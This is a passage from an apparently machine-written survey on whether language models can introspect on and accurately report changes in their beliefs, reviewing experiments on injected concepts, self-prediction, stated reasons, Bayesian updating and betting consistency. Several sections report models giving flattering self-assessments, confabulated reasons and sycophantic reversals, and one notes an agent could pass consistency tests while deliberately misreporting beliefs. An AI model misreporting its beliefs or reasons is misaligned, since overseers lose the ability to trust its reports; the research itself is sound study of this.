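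Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study that deals with beliefs directly. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models claims that contradicted facts they knew, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They used the model's activations to measure how strongly it represented each answer, and sorted these strengths into three groups. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict the group for new cases. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took success as evidence that the model could introspect on its beliefs. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

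| Model | Belief measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

The names alone therefore contain enough information to match the models' performance, perhaps because models hold beliefs about well-known names more firmly. That performance therefore doesn't show that the models consulted their own activations. The models may not have relied on the names, though, and the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples, many more than the models had.

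### How an internal change reaches the answer

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how an altered state leads to a report in three small open models. They either added a concept vector to the activations at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt or changed nothing. The model had to give the affected token's label or answer "none". The prompt was the same in both cases, so an observer could not have learned the answer by reading it. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not infer the answer from its own text either.

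| Model | Correct label after injection | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and guessing a label at random would be right 10% of the time. The labels made a large difference. When they were digits in shuffled order, Llama falsely reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one. The figures in the first column are higher than they would be for concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary test.

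Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produced the answers. Models compute attention in many parallel units called *heads*. In each model, they found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that helped select the label. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still supplied the location. Redirecting the router heads' attention to another token often made the model report that token instead.

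This answers part of the objection from Singh and colleagues. Random vectors of the same size did not let the models find the right token, so the models were not just reacting to a large disturbance. A general sensitivity to irregular inputs would also not let them locate the change when the prompt text stayed the same.

But the two teams disagree about what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues use Lindsey's criteria, under which detecting an internal irregularity can count. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the irregularity as a fact about its own processing. They compare the model to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. The message could be reliable even though the program does not monitor itself in this sense. The gate heads might be a more elaborate version of that threshold.

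The gate heads also show that a model can carry information about a change and still report that nothing changed. A model's report that its belief has not changed is therefore weak evidence that the belief stayed the same.

### When a model can describe what training changed

If further training changes a belief, a new conversation contains no text from which the model could infer the change. An accurate report would have to come from the weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied when such reports become possible. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden preferences for five attributes, such as price and noise, and chose the option with the higher value of

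$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's rating on an attribute and $p_i$ is how much the character cares about it. The training examples contained only choices and never stated the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model for the values of $p_i$ and compared its answers with the values they had inferred from its choices. These are the correlations for a model with 32 billion weights at two points in its training:

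| Checkpoint | Choices and intended preferences | Reports and actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to act on the preferences long before it could report them, and nobody trained it to report them. Smaller models from the same family learned to make choices about as well, but the reports of the 4B and 8B versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

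Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it in early enough layers, where the mechanisms that put information into words can use it. When they trained all 40 layers of a 14B model, it did not learn to report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

They also tested whether this difference could identify accurate reporters without checking what they reported. In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, they estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. This fits the idea that the accurate reporters use the same stored preference for both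 tasks. However, all the accurate reporters started from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier checkpoint, so some of the difference may come from the extra training. The reports also concern a fictional character's preferences, and a model's beliefs about itself might work differently.

A newly trained model could therefore act on a changed belief but describe it wrongly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a related problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

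Other researchers train a model to describe such changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, by training on many artificial weight changes with known descriptions. When they attached it to a fine-tuned model, the model could describe a hidden behaviour or summarise knowledge gained from the fine-tuning. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used their own adapter to detect all seven behaviours they had implanted. An earlier adapter had missed some of them and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. Theirs roughly halved the rate of such false reports. These methods come closest to a model reporting what has changed in its weights, but the ability comes from the adapter's training, so they don't show that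 a model could do this unaided.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested privileged access by training models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Lindsey reports that these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues object that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage but attributes it to their own learned abstractions, and does not think it demonstrates awareness of their own processing.

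Singh and colleagues point out that a model might succeed at Binder's task by simulating what it would do. This method is poorly suited to reporting revisions, because a model that works out its earlier belief by answering the question again gets its current answer. Its report of the earlier belief will therefore be less accurate the more completely it has revised that belief.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, tested whether models could recover an earlier answer without seeing it. Each model got a multiple-choice question again and was told that its previous answer, which it could not see, was wrong. To change its answer reliably, the model had to work out what it had answered before. Newer models tended to change their answers more often in this test than when they were told only that their previous answer had been lost. But Gemini 2.0 Flash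 and Grok 3 also spread their probabilities more widely across the options, so they may have answered more randomly rather than recovered the earlier answer.

Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models on nine kinds of behaviour, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model to predict its own rates in different conditions, such as different school subjects, and measured how well the predictions correlated with its actual rates. They also tried several predictors that did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

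| Prediction of a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

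The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, although they had the advantage that averaging several models' answers reduces random error. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models' estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but how often it did so varied by subject.

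These predictions concern behaviour across many prompts. A model might be better at judging the answer it has just given, because that answer leaves traces in its activations. Orgad and colleagues (2024) compared a model's own verdict on whether its answers were right with the output of a probe trained on its activations. On one dataset, the verdict separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and the probe did so with 0.85. This shows that the model's verdict does not reflect all the relevant information in its activations. It doesn't test privileged access, because the probe uses those activations and not just the text.

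### The reason a model gives for a choice

A report of revision usually includes a reason. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models give for their choices with the reasons that best explain those choices. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated high, medium or low for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and then named the most important attribute.

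The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to 400 such problems in each subject area. If $d_f$ is the first option's advantage on attribute $f$, and $p$ is the probability that the model chooses it,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

The product $\beta_f d_f$ estimates how strongly an attribute pushed the model towards the first option. On new problems, the formula predicted the model's choice 80% of the time. In 61% of cases, the model named the attribute with the strongest estimated push towards the predicted option. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the drug's packaging, so the stated reasons were at least plausible.

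The 61% understates how well the stated reasons fit when the formula predicts the choice correctly, which it does in 80% of cases. The formula picks an attribute that favours the option it predicts. If a model always names an attribute that favours the option it chose, the two attributes can match only when the prediction is correct, and they would match in about 76% of those cases. The remaining mismatches need not all be false reports, because the formula treats each attribute separately and may miss how a model combined them.

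In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni asked the same models to rate how decisive each attribute was, without asking them to choose. The attribute that contributed most by these ratings also matched the formula's in 61% of cases. Having just made the choice gave a model no apparent advantage in explaining it, which adds to the doubt about whether the reports depend on the decision. A model that says a biography changed its mind may similarly be judging which part of the conversation would be a good reason to change.

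### What a direct test would require

No published experiment seems to have changed a model's belief, kept the transcript fixed and checked whether the model reports the change. Geng and colleagues, for example, measured how models' statements and behaviour drift as the models read, but left changes in their internal states to future work.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. As a model processes a conversation, it stores some of its attention computations and reuses them when processing later tokens. The researchers added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed a fixed first exchange, removed the vector, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Because the text was identical with and without the vector, any difference in the answers had to come from the stored computations.

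When the prompt included a document explaining how such access could work, the average probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.3% and 0.2%, although late-layer activations still showed signs of "yes" before the last few layers weakened them. Wrongly telling the model that fine-tuning had altered its weights worked about as well as the correct description, so the model could not tell what kind of change had occurred. The vector also shifted answers to some unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids (which many people get wrong), by up to 26 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

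An injected concept is not a belief, and detecting one does not require comparing two states. To test a report of revision, researchers would have to control what the model believes at two points in the conversation. For the Clinton example, they could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a transcript with two passages that do not reveal where Clinton was born.
2. Steer the model towards "New York" during the first passage, the second, both or neither, without changing any text.
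3. After each passage, ask a copy of the conversation related questions, such as the one about the 2016 candidates, to check what the model believes at that point. The effect of steering during the first passage might otherwise carry over into the second unnoticed.
4. Stop the steering in the original conversation, and ask the model whether its belief about Clinton's birthplace changed between the passages.

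| Belief during first passage | Belief during second passage | Correct report | Report if the model only detects steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Chicago | No change | No change |
| New York | Chicago | Changed | Changed |
| Chicago | New York | Changed | Changed |
| New York | New York | No change | Changed |

A model that relied on the transcript would give the same report in all four cases. In the last row, the researchers steer the model throughout but its belief stays the same, so this case distinguishes a model that compares its beliefs from one that only notices interference.

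A test would also need to control for the wording and length of the conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which models' self-reports changed with the framing of the context even though the task stayed the same. Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat a neutral sentence 50 times, giving them a score after each repetition. In one set of conditions, the models rated the sentence as increasingly positive, as did a probe on their activations, even when the scores were random. A model that attributed this change to the scores would have been wrong.

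Checking the model's current answer is not enough to establish its belief, because a belief can become less firm while the answer stays the same. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, someone who started with no view about the coin should expect heads next with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but one more head raises the first estimate to 60% and the second to only 51%. The researchers found that steering could give a model the same prediction as a long record of tosses, but not the same firmness. In two models with 8 billion weights, sixteen new tosses removed the steered prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. If steering towards "New York" produced an equally weak belief, the model might have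 little to report when that belief disappeared.

Li and colleagues argue that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out how much that evidence should count. When a model reports that it has become less sure, the conversation may therefore be its only record of how sure it was before.

The claim that the biography caused the change needs its own test. Researchers could leave the biography in the transcript but stop later tokens from attending to it, and use steering to change the model's belief from "New York" to "Chicago". If the model still named the biography when asked "What changed your mind?", it would be giving a reason that had played no part in the change, as Claude did when it explained why it had thought of bread.

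## How to test a reported revision against other answers and actions

If a model writes "I no longer believe that Clinton was born in New York", anyone can test the claim without access to the model's activations by checking its answers and choices that depend on where she was born. Slocum and colleagues used such tests to measure how deeply fine-tuning had implanted a belief. Some tests are much easier to pass than others, and failing one is not always evidence against the revision.

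### Six checks

Suppose the model first answered "New York", then read a pasted biography that gives Chicago and reported that it had changed its mind. The checks in the table run from weakest to strongest.

| Check | In the Clinton example | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | "What is Clinton's birthplace?" | The new answer does not depend on one wording | The change may be tied to one wording |
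| Ask for the negation | "Is it false that Clinton was born in New York?" | The model does not affirm the old claim alongside the new one | The model affirms both claims, or handles negation badly |
| Ask for consequences | "Were both candidates in 2016 native New Yorkers?" | The change affects inferences that the announcement did not mention | The change did not spread, or the model lacks another fact it needs |
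| Ask in a new conversation | The same questions without the biography | The model can give the new answer without the old transcript | The new answer depended on that transcript |
| Challenge the new belief | "I'm sure it was New York" | The belief survives pressure that contains no evidence | The belief is weak, or the model gives in to any objection |
| Observe a choice | "Book me a flight to her birthplace" | The new belief guides what the model does | The belief did not change, or something else decided the choice |

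Passing the first two checks is weak evidence of revision, because the model can copy "Chicago" from the biography and rule out "New York" from its own announcement. Failing them is more informative, but a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the revision. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), for example, reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise when two sentences meant the same thing. A tester can allow for this by asking the same kinds of question about a claim the model never revised, such as Trump's birth in Queens. If the model gets the negation wrong there too, its failure on Clinton is little evidence of whether it revised its belief.

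Consequences are harder to copy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model holds an answer more firmly when it also knows the facts around it. They collected about eight related questions for each main question, including ones about prerequisites and implications, and scored the model by

$$S = p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

where $p_0$ is how often it answers the main question correctly and each $p_i$ is how often it answers one of the $m$ related questions correctly. If it always gets the main question right but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.6.

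Qwen3 30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when researchers added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Repeating a new answer thirty times therefore does not show that the model holds it firmly. In later tests with milder interference, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points for the 35% of questions where the model scored highest on knowledge of the surrounding facts, and by 28.8 points for the 35% where it scored lowest. Knowing those facts helped, but the model still gave up many well-supported answers.

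### Asking again without the first answer in view

Each answer a model gives in a conversation becomes context for the next, so the answers are not independent tests. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the general principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. For example, a model that says language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs might still complete a sentence about a nurse with "she". The researchers warn against asking about the principle and the case in the same chat session, because a model tends to match its later choice to the principle it has just stated.

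A new conversation removes this influence, but it also removes the biography. Unless something carries over, such as a memory file or newly trained weights, the correction cannot be the reason the system answers "Chicago" in the new conversation, and an answer of "New York" does not rule out that it revised its belief during the first one.

For a revision within one conversation, a tester can instead copy the transcript up to the announcement and ask each question in a separate copy. Every copy contains the biography, but none contains the answers to the other questions.

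### Challenging the new belief

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) challenged seven models' answers with messages such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". On average over four sets of questions, every model kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. But GPT-4o kept 60% of its wrong answers and 77% of its right ones, so resisting a challenge is poor evidence that an answer is true.

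The researchers also measured whether models defended their more confident answers more often, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, the result was −0.89 when they computed confidence from token probabilities and 0.64 when they computed it from repeated answers. The model appeared to give up its confident answers most readily under the first measure but tended to defend them more often under the second. An apparent inconsistency can therefore come from how the tester measures the belief.

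If the model returns to "New York" after an objection that gives no reasons, the tester should raise the same objection to other answers of similar confidence, to see whether the model is just deferring to the user. It also helps to record the belief before challenging it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. The researchers judged the method partly by what the agent did next, including its file edits and how often it wrongly reversed itself, because an agent's actions do not always match its stated confidence.

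### When the answer changes but the reasoning does not

A model can give the corrected answer while still relying on the old belief in its chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a small reasoning model a false belief about what the user had requested. In one case, the user had asked for a haiku, and the model was made to believe the user had asked for it in French. When the user explicitly corrected this, the model wrote in English, but in its reasoning it still treated French as the original request and explained the correction as the user changing their mind. The paper shows only one response for each type of request, so it does not establish how often this happens.

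Checking only a model's answers would miss the remaining belief, at least until a question depended on what the user had first asked for. But checking its reasoning instead is not reliable. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning mostly stayed very similar, and only the final statement of what the answer was based on changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

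### Checking the numbers

Probabilities allow a more exact test, because they show how far a belief should move. Suppose that a model gives the hypothesis $H$, that Clinton was born in New York, a probability of 0.6. It then reads that she grew up in a suburb of Chicago. Call this evidence $E$. Asked separately, the model says that $E$ has probability 0.2 if she was born in New York and 0.8 if she was not. By Bayes' theorem, its new probability should be

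$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.27$$

If the model reports a revision but puts the new probability at 0.5, its figures are inconsistent. The calculation doesn't show which figure is wrong. The model may have updated too little, or it may have overstated how strongly the evidence counts against New York.

A bet tests whether the model acts on the new figure. Offer it an even-money bet on $H$, which gains one unit if Clinton was born in New York and loses one if she was not. On its own figures, the model should now expect

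$$0.273 - 0.727 \approx -0.45$$

units for each unit staked. If it takes the bet anyway, its action fits its old belief better, since at 0.6 it would have expected to gain 0.2. Even odds work here because they separate the two beliefs. A bet that pays nine units for one would be attractive at either probability, so taking it would show nothing about the revision.

The model's probabilities must also be consistent with one another. Suppose it gives 0.27 for "born in New York" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, 0.60 for "not born in New York". Exactly one of these statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.87. Someone could buy a bet on each statement at those prices, pay 0.87 in total and collect 1 whichever is true. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists exactly when the stated probabilities cannot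 all come from one probability distribution.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the size of this profit to measure incoherence in 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of returns on a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day, each in a separate session. One model gave 0.40 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.38 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.82 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 0.78. Buying a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and selling a third of a unit of the last gives a profit of about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

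The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), though accuracy varied far less than coherence. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. A tester who finds a mismatch after a revision should therefore check whether the same wording also produces mismatches on claims the model never revised.

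Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a model that revised its belief from "New York" to "Boston" and applied the new belief everywhere could pass all six checks, even though both beliefs are false.

### Whether models update and bet on their own figures

Pal and colleagues tested updating with 767 medical records used to predict diabetes. They split each patient's measurements at random into two parts, gave the model the first part and obtained a probability of diabetes. They then gave it the rest in a second message and obtained a new probability. They also asked how likely the new measurements were if the patient had diabetes and if not, to compare the model's second probability with the one Bayes' theorem gives.

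The mean squared difference between the two was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These correspond to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information by then. The probability calculated from the model's own figures did better than the one it gave directly, which suggests that its direct answer left out useful information in those figures.

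However, the researchers had the model answer T or F for whether a profile would be classified as diabetic, and used the probability of the token "T" instead of asking for a percentage. A model that gives diabetes a 70% probability could reasonably answer T almost every time, because T is the more likely answer. Some of the failure may therefore come from treating the probability of answering T as the model's degree of belief.

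The models also had no chance to calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violated Bayes' theorem when updating on information in the context, but did much better when they could reason and run code. With these aids, they could also approximate results that have no exact formula. But the researchers supplied the starting probabilities in these tasks, so success doesn't show that a model would apply the theorem to its own beliefs unprompted.

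For the test of actions, Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They first obtained a model's probability for an event, then gave it the market's probability and $100 to bet with. In one version the goal was to maximise expected money, and in another to maximise its expected logarithm, which favours smaller stakes. If the model's probability $b$ is above the market's probability $m$, the best share of its money to bet on "yes" in the second version is

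$$f = \frac{b - m}{1 - m}$$

With $b = 0.554$ and $m = 0.454$, this is $18.30. If $b$ is below $m$, the model should bet on "no".

Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models mostly bet on the other side. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero. A lack of skill does not explain these results, at least in the stronger models. When the event was a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount. Each model also mostly chose the same side under both goals, so the bets were not random.

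The bets may still have reflected a different belief from the one the researchers measured. The betting prompt instructed the model to form its own estimate, this time with the market's probability shown. If the model only moved its first estimate partway towards the market's, its best bet would be smaller but on the same side. But a new estimate could fall on the other side of the market's probability, especially if the first was close to it. The sample prompt in the paper also illustrates only a bet on "yes", which may have encouraged models to choose that side.

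Pal and colleagues then asked whether a model's accuracy or calibration predicts its consistency. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, the events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.) Both predicted consistency in updating very well, with rank correlations of 0.96, although no model followed Bayes' theorem closely. For consistency in betting, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 with accuracy and from −0.46 to 0.25 with calibration. With only seven models, any of these could be due to chance, including the negative correlations that the researchers call surprising. The results therefore give no reason to expect that a model with well-calibrated answers will act on them.

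### Whether actions reveal more than the stated belief

A betting test has to assume what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed tests that avoid most of this assumption. Their main idea is that if a stated probability is the belief the model acts on, its actions should carry no further information about the truth once that probability is known. If $\theta$ is the true state, $p$ the stated probability and $a$ the action, this means

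$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p)$$

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In a separate conversation about each patient, it diagnoses the disease in 40 and rules it out in 60. If 20 of the 40 have the disease but only 10 of the 60 do, the model must have used information in its diagnoses that its 30% estimates left out. This holds however the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, as long as it weighs them the same way for every patient.

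This test alone is too easy to pass, because a model that picked both its probabilities and its actions at random would satisfy the equation. Yamin and colleagues therefore added a second test, *monotonicity*. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the disease is present.

The researchers applied both tests to four models on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained a program to predict the patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, then checked how much the program's error fell when they also gave it the model's action. The table gives each model's average reduction over the four tasks and the number of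 tasks in which it clearly satisfied monotonicity.

| Model | Error removed by knowing the action | Clearly monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Only one combination, Llama on children's fevers, clearly violated monotonicity. The results for the other six were compatible with choices that did not change as the stated probability rose. For the strongest models, then, the stated probability was a good but incomplete summary of what influenced their decisions.

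Rounding or noise could explain the missing information without a hidden belief. The models gave their probabilities and chose their actions in separate conversations, so each stated figure may only approximate the belief behind the action. If a model writes 30% for anything from 25% to 35%, its actions can reflect differences within that range that don't appear in the stated figure.

Passing both tests would show only that they had not refuted the report, not that the stated belief was real. Yamin and colleagues show mathematically that a model passes exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could still pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. In a separate test, the researchers found that models with consistent decisions did not necessarily have coherent probabilities.

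The same approach could test revisions. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability, reads a new test result and announces a revised probability. If it acts on the revised figure, the earlier one should not help predict which treatment it chooses. For example, the model might revise one group of patients down from 80% to 30% and another up from 10% to 30%. If it treats the first group more often, the old belief, or the information that led to it, still affects its decisions. This test needs many cases, so it could assess how a model handles revisions in general but not whether it revised one belief about Clinton.

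### When the decision rule causes the mismatch

Smolin and Wilder approached the problem from the other direction. Instead of taking one stated probability as the belief, they asked whether any single number could account for a model's answers and decisions together. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions, and gave most of the decisions in three equivalent forms:

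- act if the probability is above one third
- act if missing a real case is twice as costly as a false alarm
- take a bet that gains two units if the event happens and loses one if it does not

A decision-maker who cares only about the expected result should act above the same probability, one third, in all three. The researchers inferred a hidden degree of belief $z$ from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

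$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the form of the question and $\beta$ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. They stayed accurate for question formats and areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve them. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe these models as holding beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

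The weaker models also acted at different thresholds depending on the form of the question, and often needed a stronger belief to say "yes" when the researchers described the decision as a bet. Such a model might give an event a 60% chance but refuse a two-to-one bet on it, although its bets still followed its beliefs in a regular way. The strongest models' thresholds varied little. Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could be risk aversion, in which case the mismatch comes from how the models turn beliefs into actions rather than from the beliefs themselves.

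Caution may explain part of what Pal and colleagues found. A cautious model would bet too little, but it would have no reason to bet against its own belief, so the bets on the wrong side need another explanation. The two studies also tested different models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest in the earlier study, while the later one included models from the GPT-5.6 family.

A tester can control for a fixed reluctance to bet by offering the same bet before and after the announced revision. If the model takes an even-money bet on New York when it states a probability of 0.6 and refuses it at 0.27, its behaviour has changed with its stated belief. If it refuses both times, the tester needs odds good enough for the model to accept under its old belief but not under the new one.

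### Actions that change without a change of belief

A model may also have accurate beliefs about its situation and still choose badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a simple game. The model had to cross a small grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

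The researchers used probes on the model's activations to estimate its belief $q$ about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its moves, they inferred a function $g$ for how much it seemed to value each situation. If $s_a$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to from $s$, the gap between belief and action is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s_a)]$$

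The gap is the value the model lost by not choosing the best action according to its own estimated beliefs and values. A gap of zero means that it chose consistently.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The actions became more consistent with the estimated beliefs even though the probes identified the model's location less precisely after reasoning. However, the inferred values were not very reliable. In new situations, they correctly predicted the model's move 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a better estimate of the model's values after reasoning.

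In a separate analysis that does not depend on those estimates, the researchers forced the model to choose a move and asked it questions about the grid at many points during its reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times at points where they had both kinds of answer. At least one of its six reports about the current situation changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. The grid was in full view and most of the reports were already correct, so a change of plan would not usually require a change in these beliefs. The researchers also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved into it.

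The researchers then intervened in the reasoning to see what controlled the move. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model mostly favoured the move from the borrowed reasoning, with a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made from that prompt. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct changed the preferred move every time when the probability of the move it eventually made was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

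Changing the activations had much less effect. Steering towards a move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size did. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in up to 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that other ways of editing the activations might work better, and that one model in one game may not represent agents in general.

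If adding one sentence can change a model's move, announcing a revision could also change what the model does next. A model that writes "Clinton was born in Chicago, not New York" may then book a flight to Chicago because that sentence is in its context, even if the biography it cited had no effect. A tester can check this by copying the conversation, deleting the announcement from one copy and the biography from another, and asking the model to book the flight in each. If the model books a flight to Chicago only where the announcement remains, its action depends on what it wrote about the revision rather than on the evidence it cited.

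## Whether a belief judged unjustified should always be given up

The checks in the previous section can show that a model still holds a belief after admitting that it had no good reason for it, but they can't show that keeping the belief was a mistake, because the admission may be wrong. If someone wrongly tells a model that its reasoning was poor, the model may drop a sound conclusion and end up worse off.

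### A sound conclusion and a mistaken warning

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for security flaws in a software library. The agent traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and correctly infers that an attacker could use the function to run commands the software should block. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator doesn't identify an error, and the warning is mistaken this time, but the agent can't tell. It accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but continues to believe it.

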